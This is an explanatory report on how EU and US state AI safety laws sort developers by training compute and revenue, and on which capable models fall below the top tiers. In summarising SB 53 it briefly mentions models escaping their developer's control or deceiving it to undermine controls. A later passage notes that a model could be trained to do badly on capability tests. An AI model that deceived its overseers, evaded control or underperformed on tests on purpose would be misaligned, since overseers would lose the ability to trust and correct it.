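# Medium-compute AI developers: how AI safety rules sort developers by training compute and company size, and which capable models they miss

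## What is training compute, and how do AI laws use it?

AI safety laws in the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois put their heaviest duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Lawmakers measure size mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the state laws also have a company revenue test. Medium-compute developers are companies and research groups that can build a capable general-purpose model but fall below the top tier on one of those measures.

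The models at issue are foundation models. California's SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. This includes the models behind chatbots and coding assistants but excludes a model that only forecasts the weather. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same category.

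### Counting the operations

A foundation model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers run text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). The training software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but training takes a lot of computation because the process is repeated over trillions of tokens.

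Most of that arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the speed of a chip, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the state laws, would take roughly 10,000 A100s a full year. In practice it would take longer, because chips do not all run at their theoretical maximum.

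Nobody has to log every operation to estimate the total. For most language models a short formula will do:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU's AI Act give this formula as one acceptable way for a developer to estimate its training compute.

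A developer that trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, of training compute. The top tier in EU law starts at 10^25 FLOP, so this model falls 10 percent short. A larger developer that trained 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4 percent below the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws.

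Both margins are uncertain because the multiplier of 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, puts it between 5 and 8. With a multiplier of 8, the two totals become 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.28 × 10^26, and both models are above the line. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so if a developer reports 9 × 10^24, the true total could be 1.17 × 10^25.

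Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so P in the formula counts only these active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists an openly released model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well inside the EU's top tier.

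| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU figure (10^25) | Share of state figure (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (ÜberWeb) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (ÜberWeb) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 1.7% |
| First worked case | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 90% | 9% |
| Second worked case | 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | 960% | 96% |

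A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that peak the chips reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, uses this method and estimates 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest. Even at peak speed, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The choice of method hardly matters this far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it matters a good deal at 9 × 10^24, where different methods could put a model on different sides of the threshold.

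### Before and after the main training run

Pretraining is the long first training run on broad data, and it has traditionally taken most of the compute. Post-training then turns the raw text predictor into a useful product. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to raise the scores.

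Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, but they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their figures date from 2024, and developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would exclude post-training from the legal compute count, but EU and California law both include it.

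Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model can acquire much of the older one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and people disagree about whose compute should then count. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall copies once others have downloaded them.

Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. It also uses compute, and some newer models use a lot of it because they generate long intermediate reasoning before each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

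### Thresholds, tiers and duties

A threshold is a number, such as 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. A tier is the group of developers or models that a threshold defines, and a duty is something the law requires of that group. SB 53 has two thresholds and two tiers. Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Before it deploys such a model, it must publish a short report with facts like the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It must then also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

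Heim and Koessler see compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but too crude a measure for deciding which safeguards those models need. EU law takes a similar approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can contest this. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the systemic-risk category. In California, the compute threshold is part of the legal definition of the models covered.

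The EU classifies models, and the duties fall on whichever company provides the model. California also starts from the model, but its upper tier depends on the company's revenue. Two firms with revenues of $2 billion and $80 million might each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Both models would carry the same presumption in the EU, but only the higher-revenue firm would have to publish a risk plan in California. The smaller firm could move up a tier after one year of strong sales, without changing its model.

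### Where 10^26 came from

The state figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their training plans, security measures and results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, for "dual-use foundation models". It defined these models chiefly by what they could do, such as substantially helping non-experts to make biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023). No test for such abilities was ready, so the order told the Secretary to work out technical conditions and set an interim threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The interim threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was lower, at 10^23.

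No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP at that point. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so, and argues that the figure has no strong technical basis. Early work by Anderljung and colleagues gives her some support, since it mentions 10^26 FLOP only as an example of a possible threshold and makes no definite recommendation. The order had been rescinded by June 2025, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 still uses the order's interim threshold and repeats its wording almost exactly.

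### The developers in between

Some medium-compute developers fall outside the top tier because they use too little training compute. The developer in the first worked case, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both the EU and the state thresholds. The developer in the second case is in the EU's top tier but outside California's frontier rules, so a developer's position depends on the jurisdiction. Other developers fall outside the top tier because their revenue is too low. The firm with $80 million in sales has trained a model well above 10^26 FLOP but is not subject to California's heaviest duties.

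"Medium-compute developer" is a descriptive label that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act uses. It only loosely fits the developers included because of their revenue, since a training run above 10^26 operations is large. Both groups can build a capable model without carrying the full set of duties.

One such model is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which Bommasani and colleagues listed among the notable frontier models of March 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 52 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach even the EU threshold. Alibaba's later Qwen3 models used only 36 trillion, according to *ÜberWeb*.

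California's legislators knew they were leaving a gap. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the sponsors of SB 53 responded to objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. In the bill's opening findings, legislators wrote of sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

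## Which developers fall in the middle under today's laws?

Four laws sort AI developers into tiers by training compute. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Fines for breaking them became possible a year later, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog.

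*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws as following a common template. New York and Illinois use the same two tiers and thresholds as SB 53. The EU also has two tiers, but they start at much lower levels of compute and don't depend on revenue.

The state rows in the table are based on the text of three statutes: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Developers in each upper tier must also meet the duties of the tier below it.

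| Law and tier | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | None in the act |
| California: large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Risk framework; risk summaries; reports on internal use; anonymous reporting channel | $1 million per violation |
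| New York: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements about catastrophic risk | None in the act |
| New York: large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Risk framework; risk summaries; reports on internal use; disclosure statement and fee | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
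| Illinois: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | None in the act |
| Illinois: large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Risk summaries; reports on internal use; anonymous reporting channel; disclosure statement and fee; from 2028, risk framework and yearly audit | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
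| EU: general-purpose model | Indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| EU: systemic-risk model | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Model evaluation; risk mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

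### California's two lists of duties

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

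Whatever its revenue, a frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
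- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk, although reasonable statements in good faith are exempt;
- let employees who work on the risk of safety incidents report serious dangers and violations without retaliation, and tell them that they have this right.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk;
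- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- add summaries to each transparency report of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework;
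- run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors.

The framework is the most demanding of these requirements. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it would respond to a serious incident. The developer must also comply with its own framework, which makes the promises in it legal obligations.

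The lower tier requires much less. A smaller developer could meet the reporting duty with one web page, or with a system card or model card (the technical description that many developers already publish with a model) that contains the required facts. Under this tier, the developer doesn't have to test its model for dangerous abilities or secure the weights. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but it can comply by publishing nothing on the subject.

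The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it first appears. SB 53 counts four events as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a frontier model that undermines its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

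This act would not require a developer to report the theft of its model weights if nobody had yet been harmed.

Some summaries of SB 53 list duties that apply to every frontier developer as duties of large frontier developers. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, does this with whistleblower protections, and the summary that AGORA prints above the statute does it with transparency reports. Of these requirements, only the anonymous channel and the extra risk summaries depend on revenue. A smaller company that relied on either summary would miss a large part of its duties.

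### Duties without a fine

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to "a large frontier developer". Such a company faces up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A frontier developer with $80 million in revenue is legally required to report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

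Covered employees can sue under SB 53's whistleblower rules, which apply to any frontier developer and are in California's Labor Code, separate from the rest of the law. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay a successful employee's legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

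The act has no enforcement mechanism of its own for the lower tier's remaining duties. It leaves remedies under existing law intact, so a prosecutor might try to use another statute against a smaller developer, though it is unclear whether that would work. Many companies will probably comply anyway, since a basic transparency report costs little and a known violation could put off customers. The lack of a fine matters most for incident reporting, where a developer is most likely to have something to hide.

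The main penalties in New York and Illinois also apply only to large frontier developers, and Davis Polk, another law firm, describes New York's enforcement in the same way. Both states add a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a required disclosure statement. This penalty applies to "any person" who develops a "large frontier model", a term that neither statute defines. Since only large frontier developers have to file the statement, the penalty probably does not apply to anyone else.

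The fines are small even for companies in the upper tier. A $1 million fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, although fines for several violations could add up.

### Smaller models from large developers

A developer's tier depends on its largest training run, but most of the duties apply to individual models. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and, separately, another with 5 × 10^25. The first run makes the company a large frontier developer. The second model is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report and leave it out of the framework and the internal-use assessments.

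The company would not have to report an incident involving the second model either, because under SB 53 developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with foundation models below the threshold. The ban on false statements would not apply, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The definition of catastrophic risk also requires a frontier model, so if the second model helped someone build a biological weapon, the resulting deaths would not count.

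This applies only to models that the company trains separately. When a developer modifies one of its earlier foundation models, the compute count includes the original training run.

California's whistleblower rules are broader because the Labor Code chapter has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers harm from any foundation model. An employee responsible for incident risk at the company above could therefore report a danger from the 5 × 10^25 model to the Attorney General and be protected. But the employer must still be a frontier developer, so staff at a company that has never attempted a training run above 10^26 are covered only by California's general whistleblower law.

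Illinois uses the narrower definition throughout SB 315, so its AI-specific protection for reporting a danger covers only frontier models. The state's general Whistleblower Act partly makes up for this, because it already protects employees of any company who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 adds protection for reporting violations of the new law.

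### What New York and Illinois add

New York's tiers now match California's, but they originally differed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, a training run that cost more than $100 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with an agreement to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version uses California's revenue test instead of the cost test. This helps a young company with a large budget and few customers, because an expensive training run alone no longer triggers the heavier duties.

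For a developer in New York's lower tier, the main difference from California is a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState notes that New York's final text dropped the whistleblower section and audit requirement that were in earlier drafts. The law also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and it covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

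New York could add to the lower tier's duties without a new law. The office may make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and the statute does not limit these to large developers. The exemption from fines would remain, because it is in the New York State Senate's text of the statute.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the yearly independent audit as its main addition to what California and New York require. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules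 on frameworks and transparency. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks the company's compliance and internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to run its own tests on the model, so the quality of the developer's framework still matters a lot.

Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would enter the upper tier at the start of 2028 and be subject to the audit requirement from about the end of March. The duty to have a framework also begins in 2028. The transparency report and the incident rules have no such delay and apply from January 2027.

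One difference in wording might matter to a smaller developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model or begun to train one, while Illinois defines it as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" one. A company that finished its only large training run before 2027 could argue that the Illinois definition leaves it out, though a court might well read the three definitions alike.

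New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The statements name each company's main owners and contacts, and the filers share the cost of running the scheme. Smaller frontier developers do not file, so neither state will have an official register of them. Officials would have to find them through the transparency reports these companies post on their websites, or through an incident.

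### The EU's two tiers

The EU's lower tier covers far more developers. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is one-thousandth of the state thresholds. Trinity Large, the openly released model, was trained with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 times the EU threshold.

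The figure of 10^23 is indicative, so a model below it may still qualify as general-purpose and a model above it may not, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The AI Act's own definition has no number. It requires that a model show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a large model that only transcribes speech could fall outside it. The figure comes from Commission guidelines that are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

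The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the four duties that come with the lower tier. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, for the authorities to see on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
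- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The exemption ends if the model enters the systemic-risk tier. According to the European Commission's general guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

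artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider may follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies. If it does not, and has no European standard to follow, it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

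RiskTemplate puts the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million. Unlike the state penalties, these fines also apply below the upper tier. The EU could fine a company with $80 million in revenue for a missing training summary, but California could not fine the same company under SB 53 for failing to report a fatal loss of control.

### Contesting the presumption, and designation below it

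The EU puts a model in its upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has that figure, although the Commission can amend it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so a company planning a run well above 10^25 FLOP may have to notify before training ends. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model does not belong in the tier. The European Commission's *Article 52* page says the provider must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

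Technology's Legal Edge reports that the guidelines require providers to base their case on evidence of the model's capabilities. A small company's low revenue or the cost of testing would not help its case. It would need results showing that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones.

Below 10^25 FLOP, the burden falls on the Commission, which has to act if it wants to move a model into the higher tier. The law does not presume that these models are safe. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. According to the European Commission, the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. A model with ordinary test scores could therefore enter the tier because many people use it or because it can operate other software.

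The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists reach, scalability and scaffolding as ways a model behind the state of the art might pose systemic risk. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. A developer can add it after training with little extra compute.

On a literal reading, a model can enter the upper tier without a designation. Under Article 51, the test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute only creates a presumption that it does. A provider whose own evaluations revealed such capabilities at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to notify the Commission. In practice, the provider would have to recognize that its model qualifies without a fixed number to go by. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can designate the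 model itself.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated as having systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

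### Five developers under both systems

Five invented developers show how the two systems apply together. Each has one model, available in the EU and all three states, and has done no other training runs. Compute figures include post-training, and revenue figures cover the preceding calendar year and include affiliates. The state column shows the legal position from January 2027, when all three state laws will be in force.

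| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Large frontier developer | Systemic-risk model |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Frontier developer | Systemic-risk model |
| C | 4 × 10^25 | $3 billion | No tier | Systemic-risk model |
| D | 4 × 10^25 | $80 million | No tier | Systemic-risk model |
| E | 5 × 10^24 | $80 million | No tier | General-purpose model |

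**Developer A** is in the top tier everywhere. It must publish a framework in California, pay for an audit in Illinois from 2028, and evaluate its model and mitigate systemic risks under EU law. The EU can fine it up to 3 percent of turnover, which is $60 million for a company of its size, while a first fine in any of the three states is at most $1 million.

**Developer B** has trained a model of the same size, but the states require little of B beyond a basic report, honest statements, prompt incident reports and, in California and Illinois, whistleblower protection. Only the EU requires B to test the model, so if B left the European market, none of the four laws would require it to check for dangerous capabilities.

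B could also change tier through a takeover. The state laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which they define as companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. If a company with $3 billion in revenue bought B, B would become a large frontier developer without training anything new. A minority investor's revenue would count only if the investment gave the investor control.

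**Developer C** has six times the revenue needed for the upper state tier but is in neither tier. The revenue test applies only to companies that have passed 10^26 operations, and C has used 40 percent of that. It could release its model in California without a transparency report and would have no duty under SB 53 to report an incident. In the EU, the same model's training compute is four times the systemic-risk threshold.

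**Developer D** has the same legal position as C. It must notify the Commission, test its model and secure its infrastructure, with about a thirty-seventh of C's revenue. Neither developer's position depends much on how it counts compute. If the true multiplier in the 6PD formula were 8, each would have a total of 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU threshold and below the state one.

C and D could try to rebut the EU presumption. Systemic risk in EU law is mainly about the most advanced models of the time, and by late 2026 a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is well behind the largest training runs, since Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. But the argument would fail if the model's test results were close to those of the leading models.

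**Developer E** used half the training compute of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 5 percent of the state threshold. It has no duties under the state laws, but in the EU it must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarize its training data. If it released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, it would need only the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk if it were unusually capable or had a very large number of users. E would then have the same duties as D and lose the open-source exemption.

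## Why do laws sort developers by training compute?

Lawmakers are concerned with what a model can do, but the four laws sort developers by training compute as a stand-in. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

### The alternatives to compute

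California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a report on frontier AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of threshold and illustrate each with an existing rule from another field.

| Kind of threshold | Possible measure for AI | Existing rule of this kind | When a developer knows the result |
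|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplaces with at most 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | At any time |
| Cost-level | Training compute | Chemical plants that emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year need a permit | Before training |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
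| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU get extra scrutiny | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. A law meant to protect start-ups could count employees, while a law against the misuse of dangerous abilities should test for those abilities. By that principle, SB 53 should have a model-level threshold, since it is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The case for compute is practical and depends on when a measure becomes available, how easy it is to obtain and whether outsiders can check it.

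### Compute tracks general capability

A language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers increase training compute along with parameters and data. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. A model with lower error is usually better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. People also rely on it more, so its failures have larger consequences.

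Practical abilities improve less smoothly than prediction error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers argue that all-or-nothing scoring creates these jumps because it doesn't count steady improvement until an answer is exactly right, but often only an exactly right answer is useful.

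If abilities can appear suddenly, regulators have good reason to watch the largest training runs, because those runs produce models outside the range anyone has tested and the developer may not know what to look for.

Heim and Koessler still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each had a strength of 0.8, and compute were related to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

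They also compare compute with ten other measures. The ratings are their own first-pass judgements, and four of the measures show the trade-off:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | Ease of outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
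| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Compute does at least as well as the other three in every column except the first, which reflects the laws' ultimate purpose. Company revenue is not among the eleven measures.

### Developers know it before training starts

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, because they choose the number of parameters and tokens and can put these into the 6PD formula. They have to make a similar estimate anyway to reserve chips and set a budget. Nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of them highly unreliable.

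If a law imposes duties during training, developers need to know early that it covers them. A thief could copy a model's weights before the developer has run any safety tests, so security has to be in place during training. Bommasani and colleagues add that a law can hardly regulate how developers handle training data if they learn only after release that it covers them.

The EU uses this advantage in its early notification rule. The state laws also apply from the start of a training run above 10^26 operations, but few of a smaller frontier developer's duties matter before deployment.

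### A count leaves less room for argument

A company needs to know whether a law applies to it. A compute threshold usually makes this clear, because most models are far above or below it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) make this point about order-of-magnitude differences in compute in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report. Models close to a threshold are harder to classify, and the Institute for Law & AI's article notes that the industry has no standard way to measure or report compute.

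Measuring a model's capabilities takes much more judgement than measuring its training compute. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and researchers use several competing tests for the same ability. The score can also be too high if the test questions were in the training data. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, because the tester may have failed to find it. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also takes rare expertise and involves information that governments want to keep secret.

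Tests are also easier to game than training compute. A developer trying to stay below a capability threshold could choose tests that its model does badly on, or train the model to do badly on them, without making it less useful to customers. If it cut its training compute without improving its methods, it would generally get a worse model.

Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so their records give a rough compute total for any customer who trains on rented chips. Outside checks matter because a law may fail if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that had this problem.

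### What a training run costs

Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold spares developers who cannot afford them. Anyone who can pay for a run above the threshold can probably also pay for safety tests and lawyers. How well this works depends on the price of the run:

cost = C ÷ (3,600 × s) × p

Here C is training compute, s is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and p is the hourly price of one chip. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour.

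Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, while a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million.

The price is close to the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 for renting an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, though they called their figure rather optimistic. The H100's peak speed is roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, so 4 × 10^14 is about 40 percent of its peak. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP implies a faster rate, about 7 × 10^14.

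| Useful operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^14 (implied by Heim and Koessler) | $1.80 | $7 million | $70 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $1 | $7 million | $69 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $14 million | $139 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $3 | $21 million | $208 million |
| 3 × 10^14 | $3 | $28 million | $278 million |

These figures cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs, which can cost more than the run itself. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, 10^26 FLOP is roughly five times the compute of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. That makes GPT-4's run about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $28 million at the middle rate in the table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developing GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million.

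Even so, a well-funded start-up could afford to reach the EU's threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which is an ordinary sum for an AI company with venture capital. Developer D from the earlier examples, with $80 million in revenue, could pay for it with about a sixth of one year's sales. The argument from cost therefore supports the state threshold much better than the EU one, because a run at the state threshold costs $139 million, more than a university group or a small company is likely to spend.

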